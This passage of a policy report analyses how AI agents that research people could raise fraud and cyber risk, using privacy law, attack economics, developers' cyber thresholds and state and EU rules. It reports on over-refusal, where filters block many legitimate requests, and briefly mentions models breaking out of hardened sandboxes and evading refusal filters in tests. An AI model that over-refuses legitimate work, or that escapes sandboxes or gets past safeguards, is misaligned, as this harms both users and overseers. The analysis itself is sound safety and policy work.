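A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the criminal history files of several brothers. The FBI released the dead brothers' files but withheld the file on Charles Medico, the only one still living. The journalists sued in 1979, and a decade later the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FBI. According to *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, the correspondent could have found arrest information at local courthouses. The Court still held that the information was "practically obscure"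 and that releasing the compiled file would invade Medico's privacy.

The U.S. Department of Justice, which won the case, called the decision "strikingly broad" in *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), but it is a limited precedent for AI. The Court decided when the government may withhold a file it has already compiled, not whether a private person may visit the courthouses and compile the same file, or whether a company may sell a tool that does so. The decision supports the claim that compiling public facts can cause a harm of its own, but it leaves open who should prevent that harm.

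Daniel Solove, an American legal scholar, developed this idea into a broader account of privacy. In *Access and Aggregation*, Solove (2002) argued that privacy is an expectation about how accessible information is, so even a public fact can become too easy to get. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, Solove (2006) classified kinds of privacy harm, including aggregation, which means gathering scattered information about a person. Solove wrote, "The whole becomes greater than the parts" (quoted on Open Rights Group's wiki page about the article), because combined facts can reveal something that none of them reveals alone. According to the same page, aggregation can also be useful, for example when a shop recommends products based on past purchases.

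In a classic result recounted by Lermen and colleagues, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that gender, postcode and date of birth together single out 87% of the US population, even though millions of Americans share any given gender and many thousands share a postcode or a date of birth.

There is some evidence that aggregation matters for fraud too. In the survey experiment by Francia and colleagues, personal details made a clear difference only at the most detailed level, which added a coworker and a shared project. That fits Solove's account, but those two facts might have been just as persuasive without the other details.

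In a modern version of the argument, Lermen and colleagues write that language models threaten anonymity mainly by reducing cost, not necessarily by exceeding human ability, since a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. Investigators' time was expensive, so clients reserved it for valuable targets. Cheaper research is throughput uplift, and comparing which facts an agent and a search engine can each find would not measure it.

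In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Woodrow Hartzog later applied the argument to bulk collection of web data, arguing that public availability shouldn't give collectors "a free pass".

### How many more people become worth attacking?

Some simple economics can test both arguments. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research has long argued that cost is the main limit on cybercrime. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that an attack makes sense for a criminal who wants money only if the average gain exceeds the average cost. The average has to include failed attempts, and the cost has to include finding victims and turning access into money. If r is the cost of researching one target, o is every other cost per target and g is the average gain per attempt, a target is worth attacking when

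g > r + o

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that ordinary people are less likely to be singled out. An attacker who spends effort on each victim reaches far fewer people than one who sends everyone the same message, and so has to choose victims who are worth more than average.

In an invented example, a fraudster could target any of 100,000 people. The average gain per attempt is $400 for 100 of them, $60 for another 900, $5 for another 9,000, and 50 cents for the remaining 90,000. Researching one person by hand costs $100. An agent can do it for $13 this year, and the price then falls 13-fold a year. The last three columns show how many people are worth attacking under different assumptions about the other costs.

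| Research method | Research cost per target | Other costs of $2 | Other costs of $2, plus $4 to check the agent's work | Other costs of $80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent, this year | $13 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Agent, one year later | $1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Agent, two years later | $0.08 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

When the other costs are $2, the number of people worth attacking rises a hundredfold, so the case for concern is right. When they are $80, the agent raises the fraudster's profit on each of the same 100 people from $220 to $307 this year but adds no new targets. The middle case falls in between, because a person still has to check each file and that labour doesn't get cheaper as the model does.

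The number of victims can also overstate the increase in losses. In the $2 column, the number of people attacked grows a hundredfold, but the fraudster's total takings grow only about 3.5 times, from $40,000 to $139,000, because the new victims are worth much less. How bad this is depends partly on whether we count dollars or people, since a small loss can hurt a poor victim more than a large loss hurts a rich one.

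The 13-fold rate comes from Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that this price fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

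Reconnaissance may not become cheaper at the same rate. None of the five benchmarks measures research on people, and Roodman and Bye describe benchmarks as an imperfect proxy for what AI really costs. The price of a given level of performance also falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate, 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier work by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but threefold on another.

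The exact rate at which research gets cheaper matters far less than the other costs, because once research costs a few cents, further reductions change almost nothing. In the example, a fivefold annual fall gives the same numbers of targets as a 13-fold fall, and a threefold fall delays the last increase by a year.

Herley gives a good reason to think these other costs are often high. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so thieves need "money mules" to receive stolen payments and send them on in a form that can't be reversed. A thief can use each mule only once or twice. Herley therefore thinks the supply of mules, not of stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft.

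But AI may also reduce some of the other costs. Many frauds need hours of conversation with the victim, and in the romance-scam experiment described earlier, people complied more often with an AI agent than with a human. A fraudster in the last column who automated most of that work could move to the first. An analysis that holds everything except research constant could therefore underestimate how much AI overall increases the number of targets.

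The calculation also applies only to criminals who want money. A stalker may put great effort into one person with no prospect of profit. Easier research still helps a stalker who would otherwise have given up, but we can't estimate how many such people there are without an equivalent of the break-even point.

### Do errors protect people?

Wrong profiles waste an attacker's effort. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as the attacker's version of a false alarm. If a share d of targets would yield a net gain G and each wasted attempt costs C, attacking all of them is profitable only if

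d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of targets are profitable, for example, each success has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

The same formula shows how much identification errors matter. In the invented example about anonymous accounts, the system was right 91% of the time when everyone could be found, but only 12% of the time when one person in a hundred could be. An attacker makes money in the first case if a correct identification is worth more than about a tenth of what a wasted attempt costs, and in the second only if it is worth more than seven times that cost.

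Errors therefore partly protect people who are hard to find, but less so as attempts get cheaper. To break even, the attacker in the second case needs to gain about $750 from each correct answer if an attempt costs $102, but only $22 if it costs $3. An attacker who accepts being wrong seven times out of eight will also bother many strangers who were not the target.

Errors hinder an attacker much less when the attacker starts from a known name. Heiding and colleagues judged 88% of their agent's profiles correct and sufficient, so the failures raise the cost of each good profile by only about 14%.

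Better research could also help attackers choose their victims, which may help them more than a more persuasive message would. Herley's 2016 paper gives the example of an attacker who needs one success in every 20 attempts when only one person in 10,000 is a profitable target. To reach that rate, the attacker has to find traits that are about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. This is very hard. By Herley's figures, even after decades of work on the test, a positive mammogram is only about 15 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. The phishing experiments described earlier measured whether people clicked, not whether research helped an attacker choose victims, so we don't know how good agents are at this.

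### Does mass fraud need personal details?

Much fraud works without any research on the victim. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) reports that most US adults said in a February 2026 poll that they face scam attempts every day. With so many people targeted, few can have been worth researching by hand. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that 17% of Americans had lost money to a scam or cyberattack at some point, including those who later got it back.

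Herley's 2012 paper explains why some fraudsters may not want a more believable message. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to a long conversation. An absurd story about a fortune in Nigeria puts off nearly everyone but the most gullible, so the scammer spends time only on promising victims. A well-researched email might attract more replies from people who would later become suspicious.

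This is a good argument that better research would change little for the cheapest frauds, at least while research costs more than a few cents per person. In another invented example, suppose a successful fraud brings in $100. Research that costs $3 per person is worthwhile only if it produces at least three more successes per hundred people. At three cents per person, roughly what the AI system at Braunschweig cost per email, it needs to produce only three more successes per ten thousand. Personal details might therefore become routine in mass fraud even if their effect is small.

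### Defenders and other legitimate users

Defenders can use the same agents. A security team could have an agent research its own employer and then remove or correct whatever would help an attacker. Kapoor and colleagues include new defences in their fifth step for this reason, and they argue that defenders' better access to their own systems gives them an advantage in finding software flaws.

That advantage is smaller in reconnaissance. A company can fix its own software, but it can't edit what other people have published about its staff. Individuals are in an even weaker position, since most have no security team and many don't know what is online about them. Organisations will probably get more protection from these tools than individuals will.

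Restricting the tools would also burden people who use them legitimately, such as journalists. In the 1989 case, for example, the people denied the file were reporters.

Legitimate users probably far outnumber attackers, so even a good filter will probably block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests to research a named person, and 1% come from attackers. A filter that blocks 80% of attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's would stop 8,000 malicious requests and 49,500 legitimate ones, or about six legitimate requests for every malicious one. If the filter blocked only 1% of legitimate requests, the ratio would fall to about 1.2 to one.

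Such improvements seem possible. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than the previous model in early tests, and the company says its safeguards are as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If the new safeguards still stop every harmful request that the old ones did, more than half of the earlier blocks prevented no harm. Requests to research people may be different, because the wording often doesn't reveal the purpose. Checking who the user is may work better, as it seems to have done when OpenAI verified the account of the evaluators testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

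The marginal risk argument applies to legitimate users as well. If a search engine gives an attacker nearly everything an agent would, it does the same for a journalist, so the journalist loses little when an agent refuses. If agents save attackers days of work, a refusal means days of extra work for a journalist. Claiming that agents add nothing for criminals but are indispensable to journalists is inconsistent, unless the two groups benefit differently. For example, journalists have to check every fact before publishing, while fraudsters can tolerate errors, so an unreliable agent may save fraudsters more time.

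### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

The most important factual questions seem to be how much an agent saves compared with a search engine, whether research is what limits attackers, and how often safeguards block legitimate users.

A randomised trial of the kind described earlier could answer the first. If the agent saved people little time and didn't improve their research, the case against counting this work as dangerous uplift would be much stronger. The profiling study's large saving suggests otherwise, but the study had no comparison group using only a search engine.

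For the second question, the most direct evidence would be attackers' records of how much time and money they spend on each stage. Investigators sometimes recover such records from seized servers. Researchers could also test the break-even argument without them. If research was the limiting cost, tailored fraud should spread to people with less money, and the average loss per tailored attempt should fall. In the $2 column of the example, the average gain per attempt falls from $400 to about $14. Regular surveys could ask people whether the scam messages they received contained correct personal details and compare the answers by income. If tailored messages stay concentrated on executives and the wealthy while AI prices keep falling, some other cost is probably the limit.

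Broader surveys are less informative. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports that Epoch AI's June and September polls detected no increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents. This is useful evidence against a large, sudden rise in attacks. But if each poll had, say, 2,000 respondents and 10% reported an incident, the polls could reliably detect only changes of at least about 2.7 percentage points, or roughly seven million people. Tailored fraud could grow several-fold without showing up in the polls, especially if it replaced generic fraud against the same people.

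AI developers could help answer the third question by reviewing a random sample of blocked requests and publishing the share that came from verified journalists, security staff and other legitimate users. They would also need to estimate how many attackers switched to another model, since a block that only inconveniences attackers does little to justify refusing legitimate users.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same answers. Someone who cares only about consequences may see nothing wrong with an accurate file that nobody misuses, while on Solove's view, compiling it can already harm the person it describes. People also disagree about whether they were entitled to practical obscurity or whether it was a side effect of slow technology. If it was a side effect, losing it is a change to adapt to, as people adapted to search engines, but if people were entitled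 to it, someone has a duty to replace it.

The hardest of these questions is probably how to weigh rare, severe harms against common, minor ones. A rule that prevents one stalker from finding a victim might delay thousands of reporters, recruiters and security analysts by an hour each. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no way to weigh benefits against risks. Better measurements would show how many people such a rule protects and how many it delays, but not how much delay is justified to protect one person.

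## Where do developers and laws set the threshold?

An agent that only researches targets would fall below nearly all the cyber thresholds that AI developers have published, because most thresholds concern finding unknown software flaws or carrying out whole attacks. Meta's threshold for large-scale fraud is the clearest exception. California's AI safety law covers fraud only in extreme cases, while the EU's code of practice comes closer to covering AI-built profiles of targets.

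### Six companies' cyber thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to further assessment or safeguards. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a table of the cyber thresholds that six of its members were using in January. The table below paraphrases these thresholds and applies them to a hypothetical agent that compiles accurate files on companies and their staff from public sources but doesn't write messages or attack anything.

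| Company | What the threshold covers | Where the agent would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material uplift, beyond other publicly available research or tools, that lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | Below |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Probably below |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Unclear |
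| Meta | Automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, automated exploitation of critical unknown flaws, or widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Could contribute to the fraud outcome |
| Microsoft | Four levels, from Low (gathering public information about cyber threats) to Critical | Probably Medium |
| OpenAI | High: removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Critical: exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or running novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Probably below High |

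Only Microsoft's levels explicitly mention anything like reconnaissance. Its Medium level includes helping a low-skilled attacker with simple phishing by partly automating tasks such as "generic target identification". That fits the agent imperfectly, since the phrase suggests picking out likely victims rather than researching a particular one. Better research alone would probably not move the agent to High, which requires meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks.

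Amazon's threshold has two conditions. The agent might meet the first if it saved attackers far more work than public tools do. It would still not meet the second, which requires the uplift to help someone find and exploit new flaws.

Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't name any stage of an attack, so reconnaissance could count if it led to enough harm. The bottleneck method that Rodriguez and colleagues developed at the company is one way to estimate how much reconnaissance contributes. Meta's fraud threshold also depends on the outcome. It refers to "long form" fraud, which suggests scams built on extended conversation. Research might help a fraudster choose victims for such a scam, but an agent that could hold the conversations would probably matter more.

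OpenAI's wording is the hardest to apply. It gives two examples of removing a bottleneck: automating whole operations, and automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. It introduces them with "including", so other bottlenecks may count too. Google's experts judged reconnaissance a bottleneck in seven of 13 major attacks, so on a literal reading of OpenAI's wording, an agent that removed that bottleneck could be rated High.

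Two of the company's other documents suggest a narrower reading. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, has three cyber tiers. The lowest includes help equivalent to publicly available resources and material technical help with active operations that use known methods. The middle tier repeats the bottleneck wording but requires "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". OpenAI's separate explanation of "High" defines it as either working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems or meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Detailed research on a company's staff might qualify as help with such an intrusion, but research for ordinary fraud would not.

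### Why do most thresholds leave reconnaissance out?

Developers wrote these frameworks for severe or extreme risks. Focusing on software flaws is reasonable if the aim is to prevent a single catastrophe, because a profile of a target exposes only one person or organisation.

A threshold based on the severity of a single attack works less well for harm that accumulates across many attacks. The Frontier Model Forum says it is an open question how to treat uplift spread across many novices, compared with uplift that helps one attacker carry out a very large attack. Easier reconnaissance could cause a great deal of total harm even if no single attack is severe.

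Most of the thresholds also focus on capability uplift for low-skilled people and leave out the throughput uplift a professional fraudster would gain. OpenAI's reference to scaling is the clearest attempt to cover throughput uplift. The Forum acknowledges that the frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though these groups may be able to do the most damage.

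The threshold determines whether a developer adds stronger safeguards, but the developer's ordinary rules against misuse can still apply to an agent below it. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than its predecessor when it works as an agent.

The Forum recommends testing reconnaissance. It lists five tasks on which developers should check whether a model does significantly better than other available resources. One of these tasks, attack planning, includes "collecting information on particular targets". The Forum also says that evaluations may test whether a model can collect open-source intelligence. But a developer could follow this advice and find a large improvement, yet still have no threshold that the result clearly crosses.

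### How much uplift is "significant"?

Several companies set the threshold at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these words have no agreed definition. Developers therefore have to use their own judgement, which makes their decisions hard to compare. The Forum suggests that companies try to agree on a definition.

Any definition would need a baseline. If a company called a threefold saving significant, the agent in the earlier invented example would cross the threshold when compared with a search engine (3.7 times cheaper) but not when compared with last year's model (1.2 times cheaper). Amazon's comparison with "other publicly available research or tools" could give either result, depending on whether older models count as tools.

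OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons compares a novice using the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids the "boiling frog" problem described earlier. OpenAI's cyber tiers have no baseline date. The company calls them "measurable thresholds", but they don't specify how much uplift is substantial or how to measure it.

A threshold for reconnaissance could specify the user, the baseline and the measure. For example, a developer might investigate further if people without investigative training could produce accurate files for a tenth of what it cost with 2021 tools. The figure of a tenth would be partly arbitrary, but developers using the same definition could compare their results.

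### How did OpenAI judge its 2026 models?

Before OpenAI releases a model at the High level, its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and it later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, was Critical. It paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

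By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have learned about some of the flaws used in that benchmark during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

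This is strong evidence about exploitation, but it shows almost nothing about reconnaissance. In ExploitBench, OpenAI gives the model the vulnerable software, a short description of the flaw and the code that fixes it. ExploitGym, another of its tests, also supplies a demonstration of the flaw. The model therefore starts with information a real attacker might have to find, and it doesn't have to choose or research a victim.

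OpenAI's August announcement followed a cautious rule. According to its governance framework, the company has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. Some of its evaluations can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above one. The rule is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but it protects people only from the abilities that a threshold covers, so it doesn't help with reconnaissance if the developer has set no threshold for it.

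OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with limits on its cyber capabilities. Only a small group of testers would initially get the most advanced features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests where people or programs try to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk, and warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

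These restrictions probably make little difference to someone who wants a file on a company's staff, because ordinary web research doesn't require advanced hacking features. Stricter refusals for suspicious accounts might help more, if the developer extends them to requests about people.

OpenAI may soon change its rules. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework. The September decision on Astra still used the definition of Critical in the Forum's table.

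### Other developers' decisions

Anthropic also limited access to its most capable models in 2026. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Mythos 5 initially went only to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, while Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, was available to any paying customer. Anthropic says that its next release, Fable 5.1, blocks the same potentially risky exchanges as Fable 5, except that it allows users to look for flaws in source code.

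Anthropic's restrictions don't correspond to a threshold as neatly as OpenAI's do. The wording in the Forum's table comes from a version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate. Reaching that ability did not automatically require a higher level of safeguards, as reaching the chemical and biological weapons thresholds did. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 under that policy's successor and the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, and formally rated the model "CB-1" for chemical and biological risks. A company can therefore restrict a model's cyber abilities without announcing that the model has crossed a cyber threshold, so a list of declared crossings will miss some models that developers considered dangerous.

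An older case shows that a test can be far from the threshold it is meant to inform. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) describe how Amazon applied its framework to the model, which was released that year. They used questions about security, 40 public capture-the-flag challenges, and expert tests of whether the model would help write malware or find unknown flaws. They concluded that the model was safe to release.

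Amazon's threshold concerns uplift beyond what public research and tools provide, but the automated tests compared Nova Premier with Amazon's previous model. Krishna and colleagues also counted the model's refusals and content filters in its favour. In one challenge, a filter stopped the model before it could finish an attack. That is useful evidence about the product Amazon released, but it may not show what the model could do if someone got past the filter. The Forum's report says that developers often measure a model's maximum ability by testing it before they add safeguards.

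### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. It defines what counts as such a risk but doesn't set its own cyber threshold.

The harm has to be very large. A model must pose a foreseeable risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

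- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- escape the control of its developer or user
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight

The Act excludes risks from information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion clearly covers a single fact, such as a manager's name on a company website, but it is less clear whether it covers a compiled profile. If an agent combines facts from 20 websites, each fact is public, but there may be no similar profile anywhere else. A court might apply the US Supreme Court's reasoning about Charles Medico's criminal record, although that case concerned government files.

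The question may rarely matter, because most reconnaissance falls outside the definition. Reading public information about a company is not a cyberattack or a theft. If a criminal then uses the research in an attack, the criminal is usually directing the AI system, as in most of the campaigns described earlier, so the system is not acting without meaningful human oversight.

The Act can cover fraud, because its definition of theft includes theft by false pretences, which means obtaining property by deception. But an agent would have to commit the fraud largely on its own, and a single incident would have to cause $1 billion in losses. At the $136 average payoff that Heiding and colleagues assumed for phishing, that would take about 7.4 million successful frauds. Frauds against companies could reach that total with far fewer victims, but 10,000 thefts of $100,000 each would probably count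 as 10,000 incidents. A prosecutor might argue that one automated campaign is a single incident.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but an ordinary fraud in which the attacker used AI to research the victim would not normally qualify. The reports will therefore provide little of the missing information about how attackers use AI this way and how much it helps them.

### New York's RAISE Act

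New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It covered harm from weapons, and also harm from a model acting without meaningful human intervention, if its conduct would be a serious enough crime when committed by a person. That conduct could have included fraud, but not lawful research.

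New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Both states' laws therefore probably don't cover reconnaissance alone, and cover fraud only if it is both highly autonomous and extremely damaging.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These developers must also look for other risks that could affect society on a large scale. Unlike SB 53, the code doesn't set a threshold for the number of deaths or amount of damage.

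Reconnaissance could count as part of cyber offence. The code covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks by making them much easier to carry out or increasing their impact, and it gives the scaling of attacks as an example. An agent that researched thousands of companies for skilled hackers might qualify, but one that helped a fraudster write to individuals probably wouldn't, because such attacks are rarely sophisticated.

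Profiles used for fraud fit better under harmful manipulation. The code defines this as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, and includes deception and personalised targeting among the methods. An agent that profiles many thousands of people so that a fraudster can deceive each one differently comes close to this description, and one that researches an executive who can approve large payments might too. But the code refers to democratic processes and fundamental rights, which suggests that its drafters were thinking mainly about political influence, so it is uncertain whether regulators would apply this part to fraud.

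OpenAI reads harmful manipulation more narrowly. Its governance framework, published in May partly to meet the code, gives influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns as examples (OpenAI, 2026). The description doesn't mention fraud or personalised targeting. The framework sets no tiers for this risk, because OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

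Monitoring can help detect reconnaissance because a provider can see that a user is researching hundreds of unrelated people, even when each request looks harmless. But monitoring begins only once a model is in use, so a developer can't use it before release to measure how much the model would help attackers.
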